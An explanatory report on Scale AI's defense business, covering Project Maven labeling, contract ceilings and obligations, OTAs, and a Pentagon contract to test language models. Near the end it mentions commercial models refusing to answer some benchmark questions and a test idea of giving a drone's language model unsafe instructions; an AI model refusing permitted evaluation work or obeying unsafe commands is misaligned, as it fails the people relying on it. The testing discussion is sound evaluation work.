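# Scale AI's defense contracts and public-sector business

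## From data labeling to defense work

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that prepares data other organizations use to train and test artificial intelligence. Alexandr Wang, then a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it with Lucy Guo in 2016. According to Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data [Entire Talk]* (2022), the company's premise was that software and human judgment together could produce trustworthy training data faster than AI developers could on their own. Its first customers were commercial. Since 2020 it has also sold labeled data, model testing and decision-support software to US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

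One of Scale's Pentagon customers is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes, buys and tests AI for the department. Harris (2026), Scale's head of defense, writes in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that the company offers its products on the military's classified and unclassified networks. The classified networks are SIPRNet, for secret information, and JWICS, for top secret information, and both are separate from the public internet. Much of what outsiders know about this business comes from Scale executives like Harris, and most of the rest comes from procurement records and a few news investigations.

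### What data labeling is

Suppose the military wants a model that finds vehicles in satellite images. People go through the images one at a time, draw a box around every vehicle and choose its category, such as truck, tank or missile launcher, from a list. Each box with its category is a label, or annotation. Together, the labels make up the ground truth, the answers that engineers treat as correct.

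Training software then runs the images through the model, compares its predictions with the boxes people drew, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the model can mark vehicles in images that nobody has labeled. Developers keep some labeled images out of training to test the model.

Bad labels therefore harm both training and testing. If labelers consistently mistake decoys for tanks, the model learns to make the same mistake and then scores well on a test whose answers also contain it.

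### Project Maven and the first contract

Wang traces the defense business to a 2018 trip to China, where he toured the offices of several technology firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He came home impressed by the AI he had seen and worried about what it meant for the United States. "You could tell it was for no good," he told Forbes. In *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation from early 2024, Jeans and Cai quoted Wang's account of the trip but also cited three former employees who said he had expected government contracts to be easy money.

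The opening came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of Maven, told The Wire China that the project also had trouble labeling its imagery. She said the team first used volunteers from the military services, but their work was poor and inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results.

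Scale was one of the companies that followed. Jeans and Cai reported that the Defense Department was looking for a new labeling vendor for Maven and asked Scale to apply. One person familiar with the process told them that officials "held their hand" through it. A department spokesperson said the department follows acquisition rules and would not discuss the Maven negotiations. John Brennan, then head of Scale's public-sector business, declined to comment on Maven, citing publicity clauses in some of the company's contracts.

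By their account, the contract, signed in 2020, promised about $100 million over four years. The government had paid close to $80 million of that by early 2024, and three sources said that Maven supplied most of Scale's federal revenue as of 2023. Public records closely match this account but don't quite confirm it. *W911QX20C0051*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts, covers a fixed-price award that the Army Research Laboratory made to Scale in September 2020. The contract was worth $90.9 million at signing, and the government had committed $105.6 million by the time it ended nearly four years later. The word Maven does not appear in the entry, which gives the official purpose as research into methods for building "high-quality annotated datasets". GovConWire, a trade publication, described the award the same way at the time. The date, length and size make it very likely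 that this is the contract Forbes described. The Army received a single bid, as one would expect if officials had steered the work toward Scale, though research solicitations can draw one bid for innocent reasons.

Maven has grown well beyond drone video. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, is a targeting platform built around software from the data-analysis company Palantir, and Manson reported that every US combatant command now uses it. Lawfare cites reports that the software supported US operations against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. None of this reporting establishes which of Maven's current models were trained on Scale's labels.

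#### The renewal

Jeans and Cai wrote that the Maven deal would expire in spring 2024 and that Scale would have to compete to keep it. The Army contract ran a little longer, as its end date moved from June to September 14. By then responsibility for the labeling had passed to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery and had taken over Maven in 2022. On July 29, 2024, the agency gave Scale a one-year "bridge" contract for Maven labeling at a fixed price of $24 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Agencies use bridge contracts to keep a service going while they hold a competition for the longer-term work.

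The competition opened two months later, when NGA (2024) asked for bids on Sequoia, its largest labeling effort to date. A single winner would receive up to $708 million over up to seven years to support Maven and other programs. On September 25, 2025, NGA chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup founded in 2020. A government shutdown delayed the news until November, when Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) identified Scale as a losing bidder.

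The winner, Enabled Intelligence, had a little over 130 employees. In an interview for Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, its chief executive, Peter Kant, attributed the company's rise to accuracy and close attention to detail. It also had large partners, including the defense contractor BAE Systems and the satellite-imagery company Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. NGA's award notice gives little more than the winner, the contract type and the ceiling, so outsiders cannot tell whether price, quality or something else decided the award. The contract has a three-year base period and a four-year option that the government may decline, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

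The program that had brought Scale into defense and supplied most of its federal income went to a competitor. Scale told Observer that it was proud of its four years on the program and that its public-sector momentum was "accelerating independent of a single award". The company still labels data for the military. Image labeling is part of a later Army research contract that Scale announced, and Harris lists it among the services available through the company's CDAO agreement.

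### The St. Louis center

Scale does much of its military labeling in St. Louis, Missouri, where NGA has a large presence. The most detailed account of the operation is a 2024 sales presentation that the researcher Jack Poulson published. His *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* explains that slides by Scale, Microsoft and Palantir, presented at Los Angeles Air Force Base, had become public through a nonprofit contractor that works with CDAO.

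In the presentation, Scale AI (2024) claimed to have 300 labeling specialists in St. Louis, doing both classified and unclassified work. Each week they produced 35,000 annotations on electro-optical images, which are ordinary camera pictures, and 20,000 on synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from reflected radio pulses. This kind of radar works at night and through cloud, but its images look so unlike photographs that a novice may not recognize a truck in one. The staff also produced "thousands" of labels on drone video. Scale put the accuracy of all these labels above 95 percent.

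Most of the workers were not imagery experts when they arrived, and Scale said it trained them in intelligence analysis. Scale AI's *Scale STL*, a later page about the center, lists more than 200 Missourians hired without AI experience and over 50 mid-level geospatial analysts. Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), a job listing from June, offered $18 to $24 an hour for contract work in St. Louis and required the worker to obtain a secret clearance.

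The volume figures are hard to reconcile. At 55,000 image annotations a week, the center would produce about 2.9 million a year, which agrees with a claim elsewhere in the presentation that Scale supplied "millions" annually to one large program. According to the later page, the center has produced 100 million annotations for the Defense Department, which would take about 35 years at the 2024 rate. Scale may have counted each video frame separately in the larger figure, or included boxes that software drew and people only approved, but it does not explain the difference.

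The accuracy figure is even harder to interpret because Scale doesn't explain how it was measured. "Accuracy" might mean the share of boxes that sit on a real object, the share of objects that received the right category, or the share of image tiles with no mistakes. The last measure can be nearly useless. If only one tile in twenty contains a vehicle, a labeler who marks every tile as empty is right 95 percent of the time without finding any vehicles.

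It also matters who did the checking, and it is unclear from the slides whether the 95 percent came from Scale's reviewers or from government analysts working independently. In the production process diagrammed in the presentation, software proposes labels, people correct them, more software looks for errors, and human reviewers do a final check. A note beside the diagram assigns the validation of ground truth to "Scale annotators and customers". Scale also cites an "excellent" rating in the government's system for evaluating contractors, but such a rating covers performance on a contract and doesn't measure individual labels.

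The effect of labeling errors also depends on where they fall. If 950 of 1,000 vehicles stand on open tarmac and 50 sit under trees or camouflage netting, a team that labels all of the first group correctly and misses all of the second scores 95 percent. A model trained on those labels would be good at finding vehicles that any analyst could spot, but might learn to ignore the ones that someone had tried to hide. The same number of errors scattered at random would do far less harm, because random mistakes partly cancel out in training.

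An accuracy figure for Maven's models means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores recovered only after the military collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained their models. These scores are for models from several vendors and do not measure the quality of Scale's labeling. Manson said the Maven team had trouble even deciding what counted as good, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same task.

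### Army and Air Force work

The presentation also includes four examples of Scale's defense work, each with a problem, a solution and a benefit. All four descriptions are the company's own.

Scale wrote that existing Army models for analyzing surveillance imagery had no framework for responsible testing and no way to explain their outputs. To address this, it offered two products, Nucleus and Validate, which developers use to check a model against set benchmarks in every development cycle. Testing is a different service from labeling, but it depends on labels because the benchmarks need correct answers.

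Another is plain, high-volume labeling for what Scale called the Defense Department's largest program in automatic target recognition (software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data). Scale said the program had been unable to reach useful accuracy until the company's annotations brought "transformational increases". The slide gives no before-and-after scores and does not name the program, though Maven is an obvious candidate.

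Scale's product for the Army's ground vehicles was a data pipeline. Two programs, the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, lacked a way to annotate data from real driving, and Scale said this was delaying them. A self-driving vehicle combines several sensors, typically cameras and laser or radar ranging, so a labeler has to mark the same rock or ditch consistently in the data from each one. Scale offered its "sensor fusion" platform, having done similar work in the commercial self-driving industry.

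The Air Force example comes closest to day-to-day intelligence. Analysts were trying to track where Russian aircraft and air-defense systems were, and had more imagery than they could handle. Scale said that it had put its own recognition models on JWICS, where they drew in imagery and tracked the forces automatically. The company supplied the finished models as well as the data behind them. It said that information reached analysts and decision makers faster as a result, but again gave no figure for how much faster or how often the models were wrong.

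Wang gave a consistent but vaguer list in a statement to a Senate forum on AI: object recognition in satellite imagery, border and port protection, and autonomous vehicles.

### The TikTok deal

In the fall of 2022, Scale's search for commercial business conflicted with its defense work. Jeans and Cai reported that Wang wanted a contract with TikTok to provide insights for its advertisers. The pilot was worth less than $1 million, but he believed a larger deal could follow. Wang had toured the offices of TikTok's parent, ByteDance, on the trip that he credits with turning him toward defense. TikTok was also under a US national security review over fears that the Chinese government could access Americans' data, which TikTok denied.

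Some Scale executives objected because they feared for the company's future government work, but Wang overrode them. A former member of the federal team told Forbes that Wang "disregarded our concerns" and argued that the deal would serve the long-term goals of both sides of the company. Scale reconsidered after Forbes reported that ByteDance had planned to use the app to track the location of particular American citizens. Scale said it ended the discussions less than a month after the partnership began.

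Wang replied to the investigation that Scale and TikTok had never exchanged data or money. Brennan said the company had no current contract with TikTok, and both men stressed Scale's commitment to national security. Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, thought Scale had "averted a catastrophe" by pulling out, but he understood the temptation because a company might earn ten times as much from ByteDance as from the Defense Department. Scale's commercial business was larger than its government business. Its revenue was running at $750 million a year in late 2023, compared with $90 million from public government contracts over nearly four years.

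The company now presents its position on China as settled from the start. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on December 5, 2026, Fenkell (2026) wrote for Scale that it has a "long-standing policy" of not training models for Chinese labs or selling them data, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. Read narrowly, this is compatible with the TikTok episode, since a service for advertisers is not a sale of training data to an AI lab. The episode is harder to reconcile with Fenkell's broader statement that supporting national security matters more to Scale than revenue, because in 2022 Wang's executives made roughly that argument to him and lost. Fenkell did not mention TikTok, say when the policy began, or give an example of a customer that Scale had refused.

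## What the contract values mean

Scale has announced defense agreements worth up to $249 million, $99 million and $500 million. Each figure is a ceiling, the most the government can spend under the agreement. The government does not promise to spend that much, and sometimes it spends nothing.

The government obligates money when it legally commits to paying a contractor for particular work, usually by signing a contract or placing an order. It pays after the contractor has delivered something and sent a bill. The contractor earns revenue as it does the work, so obligations are a much better guide to revenue than ceilings.

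According to HigherGov, the Army initially obligated only $16.5 million on its 2020 labeling contract, very likely the one for Project Maven. It added the rest over four years, bringing the total somewhat above the announced value. That value was a good forecast, probably because the Army was buying one large job from one company. By contrast, most of Scale's later agreements only set terms for work that the government might order.

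Across federal AI contracting, obligations have fallen as a share of contract ceilings. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts obligations in 2022 at $261 million out of a potential $355 million, or nearly three quarters. By its 2026 figures, the government had obligated $7.2 billion out of a potential $91.8 billion, or about 8 percent. Part of the gap exists because agencies spend the money in a new multi-year contract gradually.

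### The $249 million award

In January 2022, Scale AI announced that the Department of Defense had selected it as a "government-wide AI partner" under an agreement with a $249 million ceiling. Scale was to develop ways to test image classifiers, autonomous systems, language software and equipment that people use alongside machines. The buyer was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a Pentagon office that became part of CDAO later that year.

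This was a blanket purchase agreement, in which the government settles terms with suppliers in advance and places separate orders when it needs something. Scale did not mention that other companies had the same agreement. JAIC reported 79 vendors in its own notice, including 44 small businesses. Another vendor, DataRobot (2022), issued a press release in February that gave the same $249 million ceiling and described its task in similarly ambitious terms, as "transforming AI throughout the DoD ecosystem".

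If the government had spent the full amount and divided it evenly, each vendor would have received about $3.2 million. JAIC's notice also lists a ceiling of $15 million per award. It is unclear whether this limit applied to each vendor's total or to each order. If it applied to each vendor's total, Scale could have earned at most 6 percent of the figure it announced.

HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the database entry for Scale's copy of the agreement, lists a ceiling of $249 million. Adding up 79 entries like this one would count the same money 79 times and give a total of nearly $20 billion.

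Jeans and Cai called Scale's announcement misleading because it left out the other companies. They also found that Scale had received no payments under the agreement by early 2024, according to procurement records and two company insiders. Brennan told them that Scale had ongoing contracts under "several different contract vehicles", which did not contradict the finding. HigherGov's entry still showed a total of zero after an update in April 2025. Classified orders might not appear there, but the insiders' account makes it unlikely that Scale had received any before 2024. The government has extended the ordering period by a year, to January 27, 2027, so Scale could still receive payments.

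Scale's announcement did use the word "ceiling," which a procurement specialist would have understood. The company had won permission to take orders, which contractors sometimes call a hunting license. That permission has some value because an agency that wants to buy from Scale can skip part of the paperwork. Scale AI's *Contracts*, a page for government buyers, still lists the agreement as open to every federal agency.

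### The CDAO production agreement

The $500 million figure comes from an other transaction agreement (OTA). The military uses OTAs to buy technology outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most government purchasing. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, explains that officials and companies can start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms. Congress first allowed the military to use OTAs for research in 1989, and later for prototypes and production.

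A prototype OTA pays a company to build something new or to try a commercial product on a military problem. If the company completes the prototype successfully, the military can buy the product on a larger scale through a production OTA. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, it can do so without a second competition if it used competitive procedures for the prototype and the original agreement provided for the follow-on work.

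*From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025) describes Scale's two and a half years of prototype agreements with CDAO, followed in September 2025 by a five-year production OTA with a ceiling of $100 million. Harris does not name the prototypes.

Suppose a Navy office wants a model that spots small boats in drone video and needs 100,000 frames labeled. The OTA covers everything Scale sells at already negotiated, volume-based prices. The Navy office sends its money to a central contracting office and starts a project agreement for the job, without having to seek bids from other companies. CDAO pays part of the cost. The government obligates money one project at a time, and the ceiling limits the total across all projects.

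Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported that CDAO had committed $40.7 million to the first project, for "AI-ready data". The commitment was announced eight days before NGA chose Enabled Intelligence for its big labeling contract. Scale was about to lose its labeling work for Maven, which had been bringing in roughly $25 million a year. The CDAO project could make up for much of that loss, but only if it lasts no more than about two years, and Axios did not give its length.

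In May 2026, CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. Harris wrote that demand had exceeded the original limit and listed customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, defense agencies and the Secretary's offices, but none in the Air Force. In Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public-sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first deal.

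An increase is better evidence of use than an opening ceiling, because officials have little reason to raise a limit they are far from reaching. But agencies cannot obligate more than the ceiling allows, so the excess demand must have been for projects they had not yet signed. Scale has not announced how much of the first $100 million the government had obligated by the time of the increase. The government can also lower a large ceiling. GAO notes that the Army gave Microsoft a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut back both the program and the value of the award.

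The original $100 million matches a legal threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the department can use OTAs for follow-on production projects of up to $100 million. For larger projects, its leaders must determine in writing that the work is "essential to meet critical national security objectives" and inform Congress. If the same rule was in force in May 2026 and applied to the whole agreement rather than to each project, the increase required such a determination, though Harris did not mention one.

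#### Speed, price and competition

The main argument for buying this way is speed. NGA took about a year to choose a winner after asking for bids on its Sequoia labeling contract, and a military office that uses Scale's OTA can avoid that wait. OTAs may also attract technology companies that do not want to set up special accounting systems for the government. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense told the Pentagon to make OTAs its default for software programs.

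The argument from price is weaker. Harris describes the OTA's prices as "substantially more favorable than independent negotiations", which compares them with what an office would get by bargaining with Scale on its own, not with what a rival would charge. CDAO's contribution makes the work cheaper for the office but not for the department, which pays both shares. It could also make Scale look cheaper than a competitor whose work CDAO does not subsidize.

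NGA passed over its existing supplier for Sequoia after comparing bids, which is a good example of what competition can change. Under the OTA, an office with images to label can hire Scale without finding out what Enabled Intelligence would offer. The military should have held a competition at the prototype stage, but the resulting agreement covers every Scale product, and the field may change considerably by the agreement's fifth year.

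Some military buyers have decided that OTAs suit prototypes better than production. GAO looked at 18 weapon systems that had used prototype OTAs and found that the military planned to switch to standard contracts to produce 10 of them. Officials said that standard contracts could give them a better view of contractors' costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. This concern applies less to software with an established commercial price than to a new missile or to the custom labeling and engineering that make up a good part of what Scale offers.

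OTAs also leave outsiders with some information missing. The Congressional Research Service lists publication, competition and pricing among the areas where OTAs are exempt from the usual requirements. Losing companies also have fewer ways to challenge an award, because GAO generally cannot hear their protests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of how the Pentagon buys AI, has warned that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested. A competition gives a buyer at least one other product to compare, though it doesn't guarantee a good test.

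### Army, Air Force and other awards

The table lists the CDAO agreement alongside Scale's other awards. The obligation figures come from databases that copy federal records, and some entries are months old.

| Date | Buyer | Purpose | Ceiling or potential value | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army Research Laboratory | Labeled datasets, very likely for Maven | $110.2 million | $105.6 million |
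| January 2022 | JAIC, now part of CDAO | Testing AI systems | $249 million, shared with other vendors | $0 to Scale by April 2025 |
| November 2024 | Joint Interoperability Test Command | Project Ascend, purpose not stated | $1.3 million or $2.1 million | $1 million |
| August 2025 | Army Research Laboratory | Data, models and software for research | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by January 2026 |
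| September 2025, raised May 2026 | CDAO | Any Scale product or service | $500 million | Total not announced |
| February 2026 | Air Force Research Laboratory | AI agents for an airborne command post | $32.2 million | Not stated |

Scale AI (2025) announced the second Army award as a "$99 million contract", without the word "ceiling". The work can include labeling, creating data for generative AI, testing, engineering help and the Donovan software. HigherGov's *Tradewinds Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Artificial Intelligence Support* (2025) reproduces the Army's notice, in which the stated aim is to support the laboratory's basic and applied research. Scale faced competition this time, with Jamison (2025) reporting that the Army received 11 bids and would decide the funding with each order.

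Those orders were small at first. HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011* lists $2.3 million in obligations by January 2026, or $4.5 million if the Army uses every option in the orders it had placed. The contract was then five months into a five-year term. At that pace the Army would spend about $29 million in all, less than a third of the ceiling, though early orders don't reliably predict later ones.

The Air Force award is for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, a planned fleet of aircraft from which the president and senior commanders could direct US forces in a nuclear war or another national emergency. Scale will supply "agentic" AI, meaning software built on a model that can carry out multi-step tasks and use other programs. BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, which collects notices from the government's contracting website, lists the award at $32.2 million but doesn't describe what the agents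 will do. They might summarize messages, help maintain the aircraft or do work closer to commanding forces, and these uses carry very different risks.

Project Ascend is a prototype OTA from November 2024 whose purpose is unclear. Federal Compass' *Project Ascend Prototype Other Transaction Authority (OTA)* lists about $1 million in obligations and a ceiling of $1.3 million, while Govly's *Project Ascend OTA Contract Awarded to Scale AI, Inc* lists an award of $1.26 million and a ceiling of $2.07 million. These figures are probably consistent, because Federal Compass seems to have rounded the current award of $1.26 million and called it the ceiling. Govly's ceiling would then include work the government could add later.

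Govly also describes the project as advanced AI that is "presumably enhancing government capabilities", which is a guess from the title. The buyer, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, is a better clue. It checks whether military information systems work together, so Ascend may involve testing, but it also handles agreements for other offices. Either way, the project was small.

### The public-sector unit and Meta's investment

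Scale's government business was still small in late 2023. The company told Jeans and Cai that more than 100 people worked in it, and Brennan counted 20 active government contracts. Scale had spent $1.95 million lobbying the federal government since 2020. Maven accounted for much of its public contract income, and all the other contracts together had brought in only about $10 million. Brennan said federal revenue had grown 160 percent since 2021 but gave no dollar amount. The whole company's revenue had tripled since early 2022, to a rate of $750 million a year, mostly because AI developers wanted people to rate and correct the output of language models.

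That commercial business suffered in June 2025, when Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for more than $14 billion. The shares are nonvoting, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*. But Wang left to become Meta's chief AI officer, and Google and other large clients halted projects with Scale. Unlike the Pentagon, clients that compete with Meta had an obvious reason to leave, since a labeling company learns a good deal about what its customers are trying to teach their models.

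In July, Scale laid off about 200 of its 1,400 full-time employees and stopped working with about 500 contractors. CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment* reported that the company still planned to hire hundreds of people in the second half of the year for its corporate, US government and foreign government businesses. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang as chief executive, told interviewers in September that Scale was moving beyond labeling into applications and services, with a focus on government.

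Droege put revenue from applications at $200 million to $300 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, and called the older data business "very, very large". He also said the company had grown every month since the Meta deal. None of these figures separates government customers from corporate ones, and Scale, as a private company, does not have to publish its accounts. The new Army and CDAO agreements, which Axios cited as good news for the company, had a combined ceiling of about $200 million over five years. If the government had spent all of it, Scale would have received about $40 million a year, a small fraction of what it was earning from commercial customers in 2023. The higher CDAO ceiling would raise the maximum to about $120 million a year.

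Scale has since looked for more ways into large military programs. It is working on Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defense system for the United States, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report in the news digest OODA Loop. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with BAE Systems to put its software into combat vehicles and other military equipment. Peder Jungck, a BAE executive, told Cushman in *BAE Systems partners with Scale AI for agentic AI defence offering* that the companies would develop and market products together and could join some of each other's contracts. They had already worked together for about a year and bid jointly on some projects.

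Working with BAE lets Scale reach military customers without winning its own contract, and any money it earns as a subcontractor may be hard to find in public records. The alliance is not exclusive, since BAE was also one of Enabled Intelligence's partners on the Sequoia contract that Scale lost.

Scale sells to foreign governments through a unit called Global Public Sector. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 article by Mohamed for the company, presents a guide to government AI projects that draws on "dozens of production deployments". A production system has gone beyond a trial, but a deployment could be a national service or a tool for one office. US spending databases do not cover purchases by other governments, so they cannot help establish how much this business is worth.

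## Testing language models for the Pentagon

On February 20, 2024, Scale announced a one-year contract with CDAO to develop a way of testing large language models (LLMs). The Deputy Secretary of Defense had set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO six months earlier to study how the military could use such models, and the department had no settled method for evaluating them.

Scale AI said it would write benchmark tests for military uses, build them into its testing platform and support CDAO's wider testing strategy. Its one example of a use was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or operation to record what went right and wrong. It also promised "real-time feedback for warfighters" without explaining what that meant.

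The price is not public. Demarest (2024) noted in the trade publication C4ISRNET that the announcement gave no dollar value. The money probably did not come through the shared $249 million agreement for AI testing, because that agreement's database entry still showed nothing for Scale a year later.

### Why text is harder to score

Software that sorts pictures of cats and dogs is easy to score. Each picture has one right label, so a computer can count the mistakes.

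Suppose someone asks an LLM why a convoy was late, and the correct answer is "The convoy arrived late because the bridge was closed." The reply "A bridge closure delayed the trucks" is just as good, though it shares few words with that answer. "The convoy arrived late because the bridge was crowded" differs by only one word but is wrong. Software that counts matching words would give the wrong answer a higher score. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* gives the same reason that LLMs are hard to test. An LLM might produce five replies that are all broadly accurate, yet differences in sentence structure could change what each one means.

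Human graders can grade the answers, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. A second LLM can grade thousands of answers quickly, though it may make the same errors as the model being tested. Scale did not announce which it would use.

### The planned method

Scale planned to start by having people from the Defense Department help write prompts and a reference answer to each. Several layers of reviewers would then check the pairs and settle disagreements. For instance, an officer might write that, according to a report, bad radios caused an exercise to fail, and a reviewer might object that the report lists the radios only as a suspected cause. According to DefenseScoop, each final answer had to be as good as one would expect from a person in the military. That standard is sensible for routine staff work, but a model could lose points for including a valid observation that the officer missed.

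The finished pairs make up a holdout dataset, which developers must keep out of training. A model that has already seen the questions can repeat the answers from memory, so its score is a poor measure of how it would handle a new report. The questions are hard to keep secret over time, because testing a model on its developer's servers gives the developer a copy of them, though not of the answers.

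Scale would next run existing LLMs on the holdout questions, which were to cover subjects such as world knowledge and truthfulness. Its experts would use the results to write a model card for each LLM, a short document on where the model works best and how well it performs. A useful card might include a warning that a model summarizes single reports reliably but invents details when it has to combine ten.

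Officials wanted to automate as much of the testing as possible, so that they could run the same tests on each new model as it arrived and get a first idea of where it would fail. Automation is probably the most valuable part of the plan, since developers replace their models every few months and a model card for last year's model is of little use. It is also the part that the grading problem affects most, because human graders would have to start again with every release.

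The last step was a system to warn CDAO officials if people began using a model for subjects it had not been tested on. Scale did not describe how the system would work. One common approach is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far it is from the test questions. This could detect questions about medical treatment sent to a model approved for after-action reports, but not a wrong answer about an after-action report.

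### How much a score can tell a buyer

Consider an invented example. CDAO tests two models on 200 questions about after-action reports. Model A gets 176 right, or 88 percent, and model B gets 168 right, or 84 percent. If a tester treats the two results as independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

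A leads B by only 4 points. On this evidence, A could be almost 11 points better than B or nearly 3 points worse, so the test does not show which is better.

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. It would fall to 4 points at about 580 questions, and a tester who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 4-point gap would need nearly 1,200. Because officers and reviewers have to agree on every answer, adding that many questions would be a lot of work.

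A paired comparison can detect the same gap with fewer questions. Both models answered the same 200 questions, and only those that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If there were 12 such questions, and A got 10 of them right and B got 2, the gap would still be 4 points, but its margin of error would drop to about 3.4 points, which is good evidence that A is better. If there were 40, and A won 24 to 16, the margin would be about 6.2 points and the result would again be inconclusive. CDAO would therefore need each model's answers to individual questions as well as its total score.

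None of these margins allows for mistakes in the model answers, careless grading or questions that don't resemble real work. A total score also treats all errors alike, whether a model leaves out a date or invents the cause of a fatal accident. In the Virginia Tech paper *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) similarly criticize single scores as too coarse to show where a model is likely to fail. They also found no standard technique for deciding when a model has been tested enough.

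### What access to a model allows

The same paper sorts government purchases by how much of a model the testers can see. With "white box" access, the government commissions the model and receives its training data, code and weights (the numbers set during training). The paper's example is software that finds people and companies in financial records. Testers can examine the model throughout development and search the training data for copies of their test questions.

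In the "grey box" example, a department further trains another organization's LLM on the department's own documents so that it can fill in forms. The testers know what the department added but not what the model learned before. The department retrains the model every six months, and the testers can repeat their tests each time to check that the update hasn't broken anything.

The "black box" example is a small search drone whose LLM turns text messages into flight commands. The agency knows nothing about the model and can test it only once, before making a large purchase. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest trying misspelled messages and unsafe instructions such as "fly through the debris". If the drone obeys that instruction, the agency can decline to buy it, but cannot inspect the model to find the cause, or change it.

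The military usually cannot inspect how a leading commercial LLM works or what it was trained on. Scale could still measure how well such a model answered CDAO's questions, but it would have to rely on the developer's assurance that the training data contained nothing similar. The developer might also update the model after the test, which is another reason to automate the testing.

### What came of the contract

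Scale and CDAO have not published any test set, scores or model cards from the contract. The clearest sign of use is that, four months into the contract, Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024) named CDAO and OpenAI as users of the company's testing product.

CDAO published its own guidance during the year but did not credit Scale. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announces tools for managers of generative AI projects and describes them as an extension of a 2023 toolkit, which predates Scale's contract. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published the same month and ten months after the office hired Scale, lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical problems holding back generative AI. It does not mention Scale. CDAO's list of public resources, with entries up to January 2025,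 includes general testing guidelines but no military test set for LLMs.

That list stops a month before the contract was due to end, so it doesn't rule out a later release. But Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the same gap after the department took its new name in September 2025. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, they wrote that CDAO's guidelines still lacked an active collection of benchmarks for military work. They also searched a large repository of research papers and found that only about 2 percent of LLM benchmark studies concerned defense. Jensen and Atalan were proposing to build a benchmark collection themselves, which gave them some reason to stress the need for one.

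CDAO may have a working test set on a classified network. It would have good reason to keep the questions secret, but less reason to publish nothing about the method or the results. The office was a little more open about a separate pilot in which outsiders looked for flaws in LLMs for military medicine. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the findings included demographic biases that could affect care, and the organizers reported hundreds of possible vulnerabilities.

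There is no public record of a renewal, but CDAO can order testing under its 2025 production agreement with Scale. The testing contract may have been one of the unnamed prototypes that led to that agreement.

### The CSIS benchmark

Scale has published much more about a test it built with CSIS. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven LLMs what countries should do in 400 invented situations. The situations covered military escalation, intervention abroad, international cooperation and alliances, with 100 on each. Scale had postdoctoral researchers and advanced PhD students write and review them.

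In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, but Actor B insists that the treaty settled the matter. The disputed land holds important natural resources. The model must choose between accepting the treaty and quickly sending troops to occupy the area. The researchers then replaced the actors with real countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, which turned 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. Multiple-choice answers avoid the difficulty of grading free text. However, the three commercial models sometimes added explanations or refused to choose, and people had to record their answers by hand.

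Most of the test's 66,473 questions repeat a situation with different countries, so the test is smaller than that number suggests. Jensen and colleagues correctly accounted for this by giving every situation equal weight, however many country pairs it had, and by basing their margins of error on the number of situations.

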